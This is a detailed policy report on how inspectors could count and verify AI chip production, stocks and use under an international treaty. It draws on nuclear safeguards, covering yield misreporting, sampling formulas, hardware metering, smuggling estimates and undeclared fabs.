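Before these events, safeguards at declared plants had a good record. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds no known major failure of the strongest safeguards system, which combines a comprehensive safeguards agreement with an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The older system, without the protocol, repeatedly missed secret facilities, and Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. Those failures involved undeclared sites, which the balances and cylinder checks described here do not cover.

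A successful diversion that nobody discovered wouldn't appear in the record, so a clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. Baker also counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under each of the strongest arms-control systems he reviews. All were caught, but there are too few cases to establish how often inspectors would catch a determined operator. The inspections may have deterred states, or states may have seen little point in stealing from a monitored plant when they could build a secret one.

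Iran's case now complicates the record. *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the IAEA said it was "not able to conclude" that Iran had not diverted declared material. This isn't a finding that Iran diverted any. Iran also stopped applying its additional protocol in 2021, so its case is not a direct test of the system with the best record. Grossi said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the stockpile remained near Isfahan, but inspectors would need access to the site to confirm it.

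## How would inspectors count chips in a fab, and how many could they miss?

No international inspectorate has yet counted the chips coming out of a fab, so the designs for doing it are only proposals. The most detailed design is in an appendix to Baker's study of nuclear verification. It adapts methods that states have already accepted for uranium and missiles. Baker offers it to show that states could build such a system from familiar methods, not as a policy recommendation.

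### Which measure would catch which violation?

The design assumes a treaty that requires states to report every cutting-edge AI chip, and every machine that makes them, to an international body. Each chip has a unique identifier. Except for limited time in transit, owners may keep data-centre chips only at production sites, data centres, warehouses and plants that destroy old chips. The table shows how Baker expects someone to cheat and what inspectors would do about it.

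| Violation | Measures against it |
|---|---|
| A fab reports its machines truthfully but under-reports its output | Instruments on the machines or their power supply; a search for unreported purchases of materials; checks on everything leaving the site |
| A declared fab contains unreported machines | Searches of the fab; comparison of the building with its floor plans; monitoring of purchases; checks on what enters and leaves |
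| Someone removes chips from a data centre or warehouse | Requests to see chips chosen at random from the register; cameras |
| Chips disappear in transit | Cameras along the way; the same random requests at declared sites |
| A plant claims to have destroyed chips but hasn't | Inspectors and cameras at the destruction, or a long storage period so that the chips are obsolete by then |

Undeclared fabs are a separate problem, for which inspectors would need satellites and intelligence.

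Instruments on the production line would be the most effective way to catch under-reporting. Suppose a fab's records account for 1.3 million EUV passes in a year, but counters on its machines record 1.4 million. At 20 passes per wafer, the extra 100,000 passes would be enough for 5,000 wafers, or about 86,000 B200s at the central yields used earlier. However, the counters don't measure how many of the dies on those wafers work.

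Purchases of materials are weaker evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says it is unclear whether the raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. Purchases would reveal a fab that secretly made more chips overall, but not one that switched some of its lines from phone processors to AI chips.

Nuclear inspectors check a building's layout against the declared floor plans, both during and after construction. They use simple length measurements, satellite images and sometimes equipment that can detect nearby underground rooms. Most of today's leading fabs are already built, so inspectors could watch construction only at new ones.

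The checks on everything leaving the site come from US-Soviet missile treaties. At three missile assembly plants, monitors from the other country lived nearby and watched the perimeter around the clock without going inside. A fence with sensors or cameras made sure that anything large enough to hold a banned missile left through a few gates, where the monitors measured, weighed or, if necessary, X-rayed it.

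This would be much harder at a fab. The logic dies for 10,000 B200s fit on about 580 wafers, which take up far less space than one missile. Legitimate wafers also leave a fab every day, so monitors would have to compare each shipment with the records instead of looking for one kind of object that should never appear. An X-ray might show how many wafers are in a box, but it wouldn't show which dies work.

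### What have later proposals added?

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors use a fab's floor area or number of lithography machines to estimate the most chips it could make. This would catch a fab that reported only a small fraction of its output. But published speeds for EUV lithography machines differ by a factor of three, and floor area is probably even less precise, so neither estimate would reveal a fab that under-reported by 5%.

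They also suggest taking sample chips partway through production to confirm that the chips contain any hardware a treaty requires. Inspectors could use the same samples to check whether the fab has recorded AI wafers as something else. If a fab hid the 580 wafers for 10,000 B200s among the 3.8 million leading-edge wafers of 2025, inspectors would have to check about 15,000 wafers at random, or about 40 a day worldwide, for a 90% chance of finding one of the hidden ones. A camera that measured the spacing of the dies could check every wafer.

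Wasil and colleagues point to chemical weapons inspections as a model for the visits. Inspectors tour a plant, plan the inspection, physically inspect the site and review the records, and they spend more effort on plants that handle more dangerous chemicals. Chip inspectors could likewise concentrate on the lines and packaging plants that handle AI chips.

Scher and Thiergart would have important production facilities register with a central verifier and firms document each transfer and storage of components. An inspector could then compare the number of dies leaving a fab with the number arriving at the packaging plant. No American export rule requires this comparison. They rate inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs, including cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits, as highly feasible and achievable in under a year. The rating suggests that inspections could begin soon,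 but it doesn't cover how accurate the counts would be.

Interviews may matter more than they seem to, because anyone falsifying production records would need help from the people who run the tests or move the wafers. Wasil and colleagues recommend rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers, and cite an American programme that pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. In 2016, three employees revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money, which led to a $415 million settlement and $83 million in rewards. A government that ordered the cheating could still intimidate its workers, and regular private interviews would only partly solve this problem.

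*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most elaborate record-keeping scheme. Chip makers would report their production volumes, technical specifications and sales to a global registry. They would log each batch of wafers in a tamper-proof digital ledger and register each finished chip at the factory. Inspectors would carry out regular and surprise audits, comparing the registry with the fab's output logs, shipping and customs papers, and large cloud companies' purchases.

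Comparing records from several companies is useful because a cheat would have to make all of them agree. The ledger is of limited use because it prevents anyone from changing an entry later, but doesn't stop an operator from recording a good die as a reject in the first place.

### How far does the comparison with uranium hold?

As a share of the total, the losses inspectors would be looking for at chip factories are similar in size to those at a uranium enrichment plant. Baker assumes that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips running for a year. If factories made, say, 10 million AI chips a year, the violation would need 0.1% to 1% of them. At an enrichment plant with a capacity of 1,000 tSWU a year, one significant quantity of low-enriched uranium is about 0.6% of the uranium-235 that goes in.

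But the threshold for chips is much less firm than the one for uranium. Baker cites Google's PaLM language model, which took about 6,000 chips two months to train. Running 10,000 chips for a year would provide ten times as much chip time. Newer chips are faster and newer training methods need less computing, which lowers the number of chips that should cause concern. But leading developers have greatly increased the size of their training runs, so a violator who wanted to keep up with them would need more chips. An inspectorate would therefore have to revise the threshold regularly.

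Chips are much easier to count than uranium gas because wafers, dies and packages are separate objects. Fabs mark wafers with codes, and a die's position on its wafer identifies it until someone moves it. A package can have a serial number on the outside and an electronic identity inside. Nvidia's H100, for example, has cryptographic keys fused into it at manufacture, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). In principle, inspectors could account for every item without measurement error.

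Individual identities also make chips harder to substitute than uranium. Someone who replaced an AI chip with a dummy would have to copy the original chip's identifier. That is easy if the identifier is a printed number, but much harder if the chip has to compute a response using a secret key.

Uranium is also easier to account for because a centrifuge doesn't create or destroy uranium-235, so the amount in the feed has to equal the amount in the product, the tails and whatever remains in the plant. The total number of dies is just as predictable, since a wafer printed with 64 dies always has 64. But the number of working dies depends on the yield, which can be 50% one month and 60% the next for legitimate reasons, so inspectors can't use the number of wafers to calculate how many working dies there should be.

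Chips also leave no traces like the particles that inspectors collect on swipes at enrichment plants, so dust from a fab wouldn't reveal that the operator had made an extra 100,000 AI chips last spring. Baker says uranium's radioactivity makes it unusually easy to track, whereas Scher and Thiergart expect lost or stolen AI chips to be hard to find because they look like other computer hardware from a distance. Chip inspectors would therefore depend much more than nuclear inspectors do on catching a diversion while it was happening.

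A stolen chip is ready to use, unlike low-enriched uranium. But the violation in Baker's example takes a year of computing, which gives inspectors some time to respond. Chips also go out of date within several years, so a missed diversion would gradually matter less, whereas stolen uranium stays dangerous indefinitely.

### How many chips could a false yield report hide?

If inspectors count wafers but rely on the operator for the yield, they could miss hundreds of thousands of chips. Suppose a group of fabs declares 10 million chips and a die yield of 60%, but the true yield is 63%. The same wafers would then make 10.5 million chips, 5% more than declared. Inspectors would miss 500,000 chips, 5 to 50 times as many as Baker's serious violation requires.

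The yield of a chip like the B200 is so uncertain that a difference of three percentage points would look normal. Inspectors would need to know the yield to within about 0.6 percentage points to limit the number of hidden chips to 100,000, and to within 0.06 points to limit it to 10,000.

The next table gives the chance that an annual balance would raise an alarm, calculated as for the enrichment plants, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

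| Uncertainty of the count (one standard deviation) | 10,000 chips missing | 100,000 missing | 500,000 missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, or 500,000 chips | 1.1% | 1.7% | 9% |
| 1%, or 100,000 chips | 1.3% | 9% | over 99% |
| 0.2%, or 20,000 chips | 3.4% | over 99% | almost 100% |

With a 5% uncertainty, inspectors would be barely more likely to raise an alarm if 100,000 chips were missing than if none were. The last row uses the 0.2% uncertainty that the IAEA expects at enrichment plants. With a chip count that accurate, inspectors would reliably detect the loss of 100,000 chips but would still almost always miss the loss of 10,000. Detection may be less likely than the table suggests, because an operator who knows the inspectors' tolerance can report a false yield that stays just within it every year.

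A false yield report would also get past several of Baker's measures at once. The instruments on the line would show the right number of wafers, the purchases of materials would match, and the building would contain no hidden rooms. Inspectors could detect the false report only by checking what leaves the fab or what happens to the rejects.

The customer would sometimes provide another check. If TSMC reported good B200 dies as rejects and kept them, Nvidia would lose chips that sell for $33,000 to $42,000 each and would have a strong reason to investigate. This check fails if the fab and the designer work together, or if their government orders both to cheat. Scher and Thiergart plan for this kind of opponent, a state willing to spend billions of dollars to get around the rules. At Nvidia's prices, 100,000 B200s would be worth around $3.3 billion to $4.2 billion, so the chips could easily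 be worth more than the cost of diverting them.

### Checking chips one by one

Inspectors could avoid most of the yield problem for chips that are in a register. They would pick identifiers at random and ask the owners to show them the chips. Baker gives a formula for the number of checks, which for a single annual round is:

checks = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M/N)

N is the number of registered chips, M is the number missing, and p is the desired chance of detecting at least one missing chip. A random check finds a chip in its proper place with probability 1 − M/N, so n checks in a row all do so with probability (1 − M/N)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for n gives the formula for the number of checks.

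For 10,000 chips missing from 10 million and a 90% chance of detection:

ln(0.1) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,300

The IAEA's sampling formula for uranium cylinders gives nearly the same answer. If 100,000 chips were missing, about 230 checks would be enough. So by checking 0.023% of the chips, inspectors could probably detect a diversion that a balance based on yields would miss.

The number of checks grows with the total stock. If owners had 40 million registered chips from several years of production, inspectors would need about 9,200 checks to detect that 10,000 were missing. Faster detection also takes more checks. To have a 90% chance of detecting the loss within a month, inspectors would have to repeat the sample every month, or about 28,000 checks a year for a stock of 10 million.

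Some chips will be missing for innocent reasons. If clerical errors and unrecorded breakages affected just 0.1% of the register, 2,300 checks would turn up two or three missing chips even without any theft. A theft of 10,000 chips would raise the expected number to between four and five. Inspectors would therefore have to find out what happened to each missing chip, and the method works well only if the register is very accurate.

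An owner could also claim that a chip on the inspector's list had just left for another site. Baker suggests requiring sites to hold chips for a minimum period after receiving them before shipping them. This could be expensive at a factory. At 10 million B200s a year, a week's output is about 190,000 chips, worth $6 billion to $8 billion at Nvidia's prices.

More seriously, this kind of sampling can't find a chip that was never registered. If factories made 10.5 million chips and registered 10 million, inspectors could examine every chip in the register and find nothing wrong. Baker also includes checks in which inspectors pick chips in a data centre and look up their identifiers in the register. These would reveal unregistered chips hidden among declared ones, but not chips in a building that inspectors didn't know about.

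### Checking the rejects

If instruments on the line counted every wafer correctly, unregistered chips would most likely have to come from dies or packages that the operator had reported as failures. Inspectors should therefore treat failures as carefully as good chips. The closest procedure in Baker's design is the supervised destruction of old chips, which inspectors could also apply to production scrap.

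Making 10 million B200s at a packaging yield of 90% takes 22.2 million good dies. At a die yield of 60%, the fabs would have to print 37 million dies, of which 14.8 million would fail. About 1.1 million finished packages would also fail. If the operator had to keep all this scrap until an inspection, inspectors could choose items at random, confirm that they were there and test them. The table uses Baker's formula to show how many they would have to check for a 90% chance of finding one that was missing or worked.

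| Where the operator hides the chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among 14.8 million rejected dies | 1,534 checks | 153 checks | 30 checks |
| Among 1.1 million failed packages | 255 checks | 25 checks | 4 checks |

To hide the 500,000 chips that a 5% yield error could conceal, the operator would have to misreport 7.5% of the rejected dies, which 30 checks would probably reveal.

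Failed packages deserve more attention than their number alone would justify, because a working package falsely reported as a failure already has its memory. A secret programme that had only hidden dies would need 80,000 or more memory stacks to turn them into 10,000 B200s. Comparing component records wouldn't reveal the false reports, just as it doesn't reveal a wrong packaging yield. An operator that declared a 10% failure rate when the true rate was 5% would gain about 560,000 finished chips.

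Inspectors could also check the fab's records against physical evidence. After a wafer is cut on a sheet of adhesive film, a machine normally picks off the good dies and leaves the rejects in place. If the fab kept the film, inspectors could count the gaps and compare them with the number of good dies in the records. An operator who had removed extra dies would have to explain the extra gaps or fill them.

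The tests themselves are harder to trust. An operator could program its test equipment to fail good dies while inspectors were watching, so the inspectors would need to control the test software or bring their own equipment. Whether a die fails is also partly a commercial decision, because one that doesn't meet the B200's requirements might still work in a weaker AI chip with the damaged part switched off. Inspectors would therefore have to test whether a reject could do any useful AI computing. After the inspection, the safest course would be to crush the remaining rejects in front of a camera.

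### Locking chips until someone counts them

Chip designers have a commercial version of the same problem. A foundry has the masks for a customer's design, so it could print extra wafers and sell the chips itself. Engineers call methods for preventing this hardware metering, because they give the designer a count of the copies that the foundry makes. (Ansari also discusses "compute metering", which counts the calculations a chip performs and has a different purpose.)

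In passive metering, every chip has an identity that the designer can record in a register. The foundry could write the same serial number into two chips, so researchers have looked for identities that it can't choose. A physical unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit whose output depends on tiny random differences between transistors. Two chips from the same masks will produce different outputs, and nobody can deliberately make a chip that reproduces another's. A chip whose outputs aren't in the register must be an unrecorded copy. But someone has to find and test that chip first, which is a weakness of any register. Ansari considers chip registries achievable in the near term, but notes that PUFs still need research on their security and feasibility.

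With active metering, each chip leaves the production line locked and unable to work. The foundry reads an identifier from the chip and sends it to the designer, who sends back a key that unlocks only that chip. The number of keys issued is therefore the number of working chips the foundry can sell. Under a treaty, inspectors could issue the keys instead. This would counter false yield reports, because a good die that the operator had recorded as a reject would be useless without a key.

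A related idea is to design AI chips that work only with a regularly renewed licence. Ansari describes a design with thousands of small security circuits spread across the chip, each of which disables part of it when the licence runs out. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand of them would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100, and take up little of the chip's area. The difficulty is making the circuits secure. Ansari says such off-switches need research and development, and cites an estimate that on-chip governance mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide enough use.

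Hardware metering also assumes that the designer wants an honest count. If the designer and foundry cooperated, they could make a second set of masks without the lock and use it to print some wafers. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the design and confirm that the chips matched it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a small group of experts from each country could review the designs under tight security and test randomly chosen chips.

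According to Ansari, governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, because tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic. That standard is sensible for chips in a declared data centre, where an inspector will eventually see the broken seal. It is too weak for the lock on a newly made chip, because someone could break the lock and take the chip to a secret site, where no inspector would see the damage.

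### Would chip makers and governments accept it?

Chip makers would object that inspectors might learn their trade secrets. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors only the access they need for the check. Hosts of nuclear inspections already do this by escorting inspectors, controlling where they go and supplying some of their equipment, which the inspectors check for tampering. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which was at least as sensitive as most of what a chip treaty would require countries to disclose.

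These arrangements could protect the recipes and circuit designs, but probably not the yields. Inspectors who know how many dies a fab has printed and how many of them work can calculate the yield, which would be useful to a competitor. The inspectorate could keep the figure confidential and tell governments only whether the count balanced. TSMC would still have to trust inspectors from rival countries not to leak it, and this may be the hardest thing to negotiate.

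Disruption is a bigger concern at a fab than at most nuclear plants. An IAEA inventory at a large facility can take up to 10 inspectors 7 to 14 days, and facilities tend to shut down for it. TSMC earned about $63.5 billion from its 3 nm and 5 nm wafers in 2025, so stopping those lines for two weeks would have cost it about $2.4 billion in revenue. Baker estimates a low economic cost (at most 0.006% of the world's output), but assumes that inspectors can verify production without interrupting it and warns that costs could otherwise be much higher. Inspectors would need to rely on counters, cameras and samples taken while the line was running.

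If they could do that, the number of inspections would seem manageable. Scher and Thiergart say that fewer than 20 facilities make cutting-edge AI chips. Adding memory and packaging plants might bring the total to 50. Visiting each one monthly would take 600 inspections a year, compared with the 2,900 the IAEA carried out annually in 2019 and 2020, according to Baker.

Continuous monitoring would cost more. Placing 30 monitors at each of the 50 sites would require 1,500 people. At an assumed $300,000 each per year, they would cost $450 million a year, about 0.14% of the value of 10 million B200s at $33,000 each. Governments that considered the treaty necessary could afford this. The equipment and production delays could easily cost more than the staff, and nobody seems to have published a good estimate of either.

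The least certain part is how well these measures would work. Baker tentatively calls the whole system highly reliable and counts at least five layers of defence against anyone who tries to possess and use many undeclared chips. Baker also says some combinations of measures appear to have at least a 90% chance of detecting each attempted violation. Baker bases these judgements on how well similar methods worked for uranium and missiles, and no one has tested those methods in a fab. Five layers would give strong protection if they failed independently, but a single false yield report could get past several of them.

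Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which one team tries to evade the inspections and another tries to catch it. A packaging plant would be a good place to start, because almost everything on an HBM packaging line is an AI chip. With the owner's agreement, the first team could report a known number of working packages as failures, and the inspectors could try to find them. Even a few such trials would be better evidence about detection rates than the nuclear record.

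## What stays outside a count taken at production?

Even if inspectors could trust every count of wafers, rejects and finished packages, their total would leave out the millions of AI chips that companies already owned when inspections began. It would also leave out chips made in undeclared fabs, and it would not show what happened to a chip after it left the factory.

### Chips made before the counting starts

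By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI computing power equal to roughly 20 million Nvidia H100s, and the equivalent of about 16 million was probably running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Epoch converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its top speed at 8-bit arithmetic by an H100's, so a B200 counts as about 2.5. The number of chips sold was also roughly 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, but this is a coincidence, because many chips weaker than an H100 offset the stronger ones.

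The stock tripled during 2025, so companies must have sold about 13 million of those 20 million H100-equivalents that year. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If that growth held through 2026, the year's sales would be about 33 million H100-equivalents and the stock would reach about 53 million. Epoch's forecast for Nvidia alone, 23 million in 2026, points to similar total sales for that year, since Nvidia supplies about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power.

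The table shows how long monitored output would take to equal the old stock if inspectors started counting at the end of 2026. The figures don't account for chips wearing out.

| Output after counting begins | Time until new output equals the old stock |
|---|---|
| Keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | about 9 months |
| Stays at the 2026 level | 1.6 years |
| Falls to half the 2026 level | 3.2 years |
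| Falls to a tenth of the 2026 level | 16 years |

The more tightly a treaty restricts new chips, the longer the uncounted old ones matter. The old stock looks minor in the top row because that row assumes a treaty that doesn't slow production. Under MIRI's fallback of banning new AI chips altogether, the old stock would be the only stock, and a factory count would only confirm that production had stopped.

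These times are for computing power and would be longer for the number of chips, because each new generation is more powerful. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled.

Sales records could reconstruct much of the old stock. Epoch AI already does this from outside the companies, and its January 2026 figures estimate that Nvidia sold about 700,000 A100s in 2022 and nearly 900,000 H100s and H200s in 2023. The estimates go back only to 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers, so they leave out the A100s Nvidia sold in 2020 and 2021. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* points out that the missing years matter little for the total because the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of the stock.

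Accuracy is a bigger worry. Epoch's 90% intervals for individual chips and quarters mostly span a factor of about two. Errors partly cancel in the total, and Nvidia's own invoices would be far more accurate than anything Epoch can infer. But a 5% error in a count of 20 million chips is a million chips, ten times the top of the range that Baker's earlier study assumed for a serious violation.

Inspectors would do better to count the old chips where they are now, which is practical because ownership is concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Auditing those five companies would leave about 6 million H100-equivalents to find, equal to more than 2 million B200s. The owners of these remaining chips include smaller cloud companies, buyers in the Chinese market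 and anyone who bought chips second-hand, and they probably keep the worst records.

### Chips that fail or retire

A running total of production also overstates the number of chips in use, because some chips break and owners eventually switch others off. Epoch doesn't subtract these chips from its totals. It argues that the effect is small while sales are growing so fast, since most chips are new, and this seems right for now.

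That would no longer be right under a treaty that held production steady. Suppose, for illustration, that factories make 10 million chips a year for five years and 5% of the working chips fail each year. The factory total would be 50 million, but only about 44 million chips would still work. Owners could hide 100,000 working chips by overstating the nearly 6 million failures by less than 2%. Inspectors would face the same trick as with false yield reports, but across every data centre in the world. As with yield reports, the remedy would be to make owners hand over each dead chip before inspectors removed it from the register.

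Retired chips are harder to account for because they still work. Epoch AI found that the median time between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years across designs. After that, owners can use a chip for lighter work or sell it. The A100s that Nvidia sold in 2022 had as much computing power, on paper, as about 88,000 B200s. Someone who bought most of them would have a stock close to the top of Baker's range without any new chips being made.

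At their rated power, those A100s would draw about 280 megawatts before cooling, compared with about 105 for the equivalent B200s, so the hidden site would be much easier to spot. Retirement therefore reduces but does not eliminate the danger from an old chip, and a treaty would need to say when a chip is old enough to drop off the register.

### AI chips without HBM

HBM is the least ambiguous component to count at the factory because most AI chips use it and little else does. But the exceptions are growing. Huawei's Ascend 950PR appears to use phone-type memory instead. Companies such as Groq and Cerebras build fast memory into the logic silicon itself, and Epoch AI leaves both companies out of its totals. Gaming cards use ordinary graphics memory, so an HBM count misses them too.

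How much AI work such chips can do depends on the task. A language model first reads the prompt. It can process many words at once, so the chip uses each number it fetches from memory many times, and slow memory does little harm. The model then writes its answer one piece at a time, and for each piece the chips must reread the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. If the weights take up 100 gigabytes, a chip that reads 8 terabytes a second can read them 80 times a second, while one that reads 1 terabyte a second can read them only 10 times. Serving many users together reduces the difference, because one pass through the weights can advance every user's answer.

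This is why Huawei can sell the 950PR for the reading stage. It also means that a rating in H100-equivalents, which ignores memory, can overstate how well a chip with slow memory performs.

Memory on the logic die is fast but small. At an illustrative 250 megabytes per chip, it would take 320 chips to match the 80 gigabytes on one H100. Chips that rely on this memory are even less suited to training. MIRI says inference chips such as Groq's would probably be inefficient at the main stage of training, if they worked at all, but that a determined state might use them anyway. MIRI thinks most gaming cards and other processors are too weak to need monitoring today, but expects governments to have to revisit that as algorithms improve.

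Inspectors could respond by counting logic as well as memory, since all of these chips need logic dies. This would especially expose designs that rely on on-chip memory. If the 320 chips in the example each had a die as large as the B200's, matching the memory of one H100 would take five whole logic wafers. A secret programme that avoided HBM this way would therefore have to divert many more wafers.

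The 950PR is the harder case because its memory comes from lines that supply the whole phone industry, and lacking HBM does not make its logic any larger. Inspectors would have to recognise it at the fab, from its masks or its transistor count. From 2027, the American export rules will be more lenient towards packages without HBM. Inspectors trying to count every chip should not copy that leniency, though it makes sense in a rule about performance per chip.

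### Fabs outside the agreement

A count covers only the countries that accept it, and China's acceptance matters most. China's own production is still small compared with the rest of the world's. About 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, while 72% has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre.

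An agreement without China could leave room for a large AI programme even if it counted its members' chips perfectly. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei has now passed Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper specifications. Epoch expects 880,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei in 2026. That would be under 3% of the world's new computing power, but it would equal about 350,000 B200s, well above the level at which Baker would call a violation serious.

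If China did join, its declared fabs would come under the same inspections as everyone else's, but it might also have undeclared ones. Equipment bottlenecks are weaker protection against secret fabs in China than elsewhere, because SMIC already makes advanced logic without EUV and CXMT is working on HBM. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, which generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028.

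A Chinese EUV machine would not appear in ASML's order book. Even at a tenth of Patel's cautious estimate of the speed of ASML's machines, it could print about 3,000 wafers a year. That would be enough for some 50,000 chips like the B200 if yields were as good as TSMC's, which they probably wouldn't be at first. Even so, a machine that would be useless to TSMC could supply a weapon-scale programme if 10,000 chips are really enough for one.

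Baker's earlier study left the search for undeclared fabs to satellites and intelligence agencies. The usual clues are purchases, electricity use and construction, and these are harder to detect at smaller fabs. Making 100,000 B200s a year takes about 5,800 logic wafers, which one EUV machine could print in a fifth of its time, even at Patel's speed. At the ratio of machine power to total fab power used earlier, a fab with one machine would draw about 11 megawatts, less than many ordinary factories use.

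Construction is a useful clue if the state puts up a new building, because that takes two or three years and satellites can watch it, but the state could instead install the machine in an existing plant that makes older chips. Purchases are the best of these clues as long as ASML is the only supplier, since inspectors would be looking for one missing machine out of several hundred. A few missing DUV machines would be much harder to find because DUV machines are far more common.

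The hidden fab's chips would also need memory. At SK hynix's HBM3 density, the HBM for 100,000 B200s would take at least 15,000 DRAM wafers a year, more than twice as many as the logic. A country that already has a memory industry could hide those easily. CXMT's three fabs can process about 3.6 million DRAM wafers a year, so the secret wafers would be less than half a per cent of the total. The stacking would be harder to hide, because it needs tools that ordinary memory doesn't.

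All this suggests looking for the chips instead of the fab, because running the chips is harder to hide than making them. 100,000 B200s need about 120 megawatts for the chips alone, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice what its chips do. The total is about 240 megawatts, more than 20 times the hidden fab's demand. The owner could spread the chips over many small sites, but each would need power, cooling and fast connections to the others.

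### After the chips leave the factory

Smuggling provides the best evidence of how much a production count would miss after chips are shipped. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and about a third of China's, and corresponds to about 466,000 actual chips. The factories made these chips openly and the designers booked the sales, so a perfect production count would have included them all.

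Epoch estimated the figure in two ways. On the export side, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and reduced the total for allegations that might be false. It then scaled the result up for undetected smuggling, using a central guess that about a quarter of diversion is detected, which gives about 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers by the volume each handled and allowed for chips that bypassed dealers, which gives about 700,000.

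The rough agreement is encouraging, but the two routes share several cases, and both depend on guesses about activity that nobody observed. Almost 90% of the export-side evidence comes from two cases. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company. The other, which resembles a material balance, concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Epoch's model allows that none of these may have gone to China.

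Trade records give a similar clue. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling, though differences in how customs offices classify goods could also contribute.

Inspectors who compared the factory total with the chips they could find would see a large gap even if nobody cheated. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, about 4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were probably still waiting for installation. That is six times Epoch's central estimate of the total smuggled by then. Inspectors who visited only working data centres could not tell uninstalled chips from smuggled ones, so they would also have to follow chips through warehouses and server factories.

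Chips could also report their own location. MIRI describes a scheme in which a chip exchanges signals with several servers at known places, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,500 km from the server. Such a reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur would rule out Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away. But the chip proves its identity with a secret key, and MIRI warns that a well-equipped attacker could extract the key from today's chips and answer from somewhere else, so a quick reply doesn't yet prove where the chip is.

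### What the chips are used for

A record of where a chip is and who owns it doesn't show who uses it. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic as its user. Chinese companies can generally rent computing power abroad without breaking American export rules, so a customer in Shanghai may be using chips that are in a Malaysian data centre, where the register lists them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) adds data on which developers use the chips to earlier data on who owns them, partly to distinguish users from owners.

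Most chips that run AI models can also train them, so a production total is consistent with almost any pattern of use, from all the chips answering customers' questions to a few per cent of them training a forbidden model. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than a quarter of those in operation, and they divided these between research, training and serving customers. A large training run needs only a small part of the world's chips. The largest data centre known in June 2025 had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.5% of what companies had sold by the end of that year.

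The same number of chips also does more work over time. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents, models that carry out long tasks step by step, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work. The gain came from better memory and faster links between chips, and does not include software improvements.

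Better algorithms add to this. If they halved the computing needed to train a given model every year, a limit of 100,000 chips would allow as much after three years as 800,000 chips had allowed at the start. The halving time is only an example, but MIRI lists the increasing pace of algorithmic progress among the core difficulties for any such agreement. Governments could respond by lowering the limit on a fixed schedule, but they would have to agree in advance on how fast algorithms will improve, and enforcing a lower limit would require a more accurate count.

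### Verifying use instead

If use is what matters, inspectors could try to verify it directly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most developed version of this approach. It considers rules about models, data and code, such as a requirement to test a powerful model for its usefulness to weapons makers before releasing it widely. Such rules would not limit how many chips a country could own.

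They also see a commercial advantage. The United States now restricts chip exports to whole countries, which blocks harmless uses along with military ones. Sellers who could verify how a buyer used the chips might be able to sell more without giving up the security aims.

The verification has two halves. Inspectors must confirm that declared computing was what its owner claimed, and they must confirm that there wasn't any undeclared computing on a large scale, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of evidence:

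- security features inside AI chips, which log what a chip does
- network taps, which intercept the data that chips exchange
- sensors outside the chips, such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

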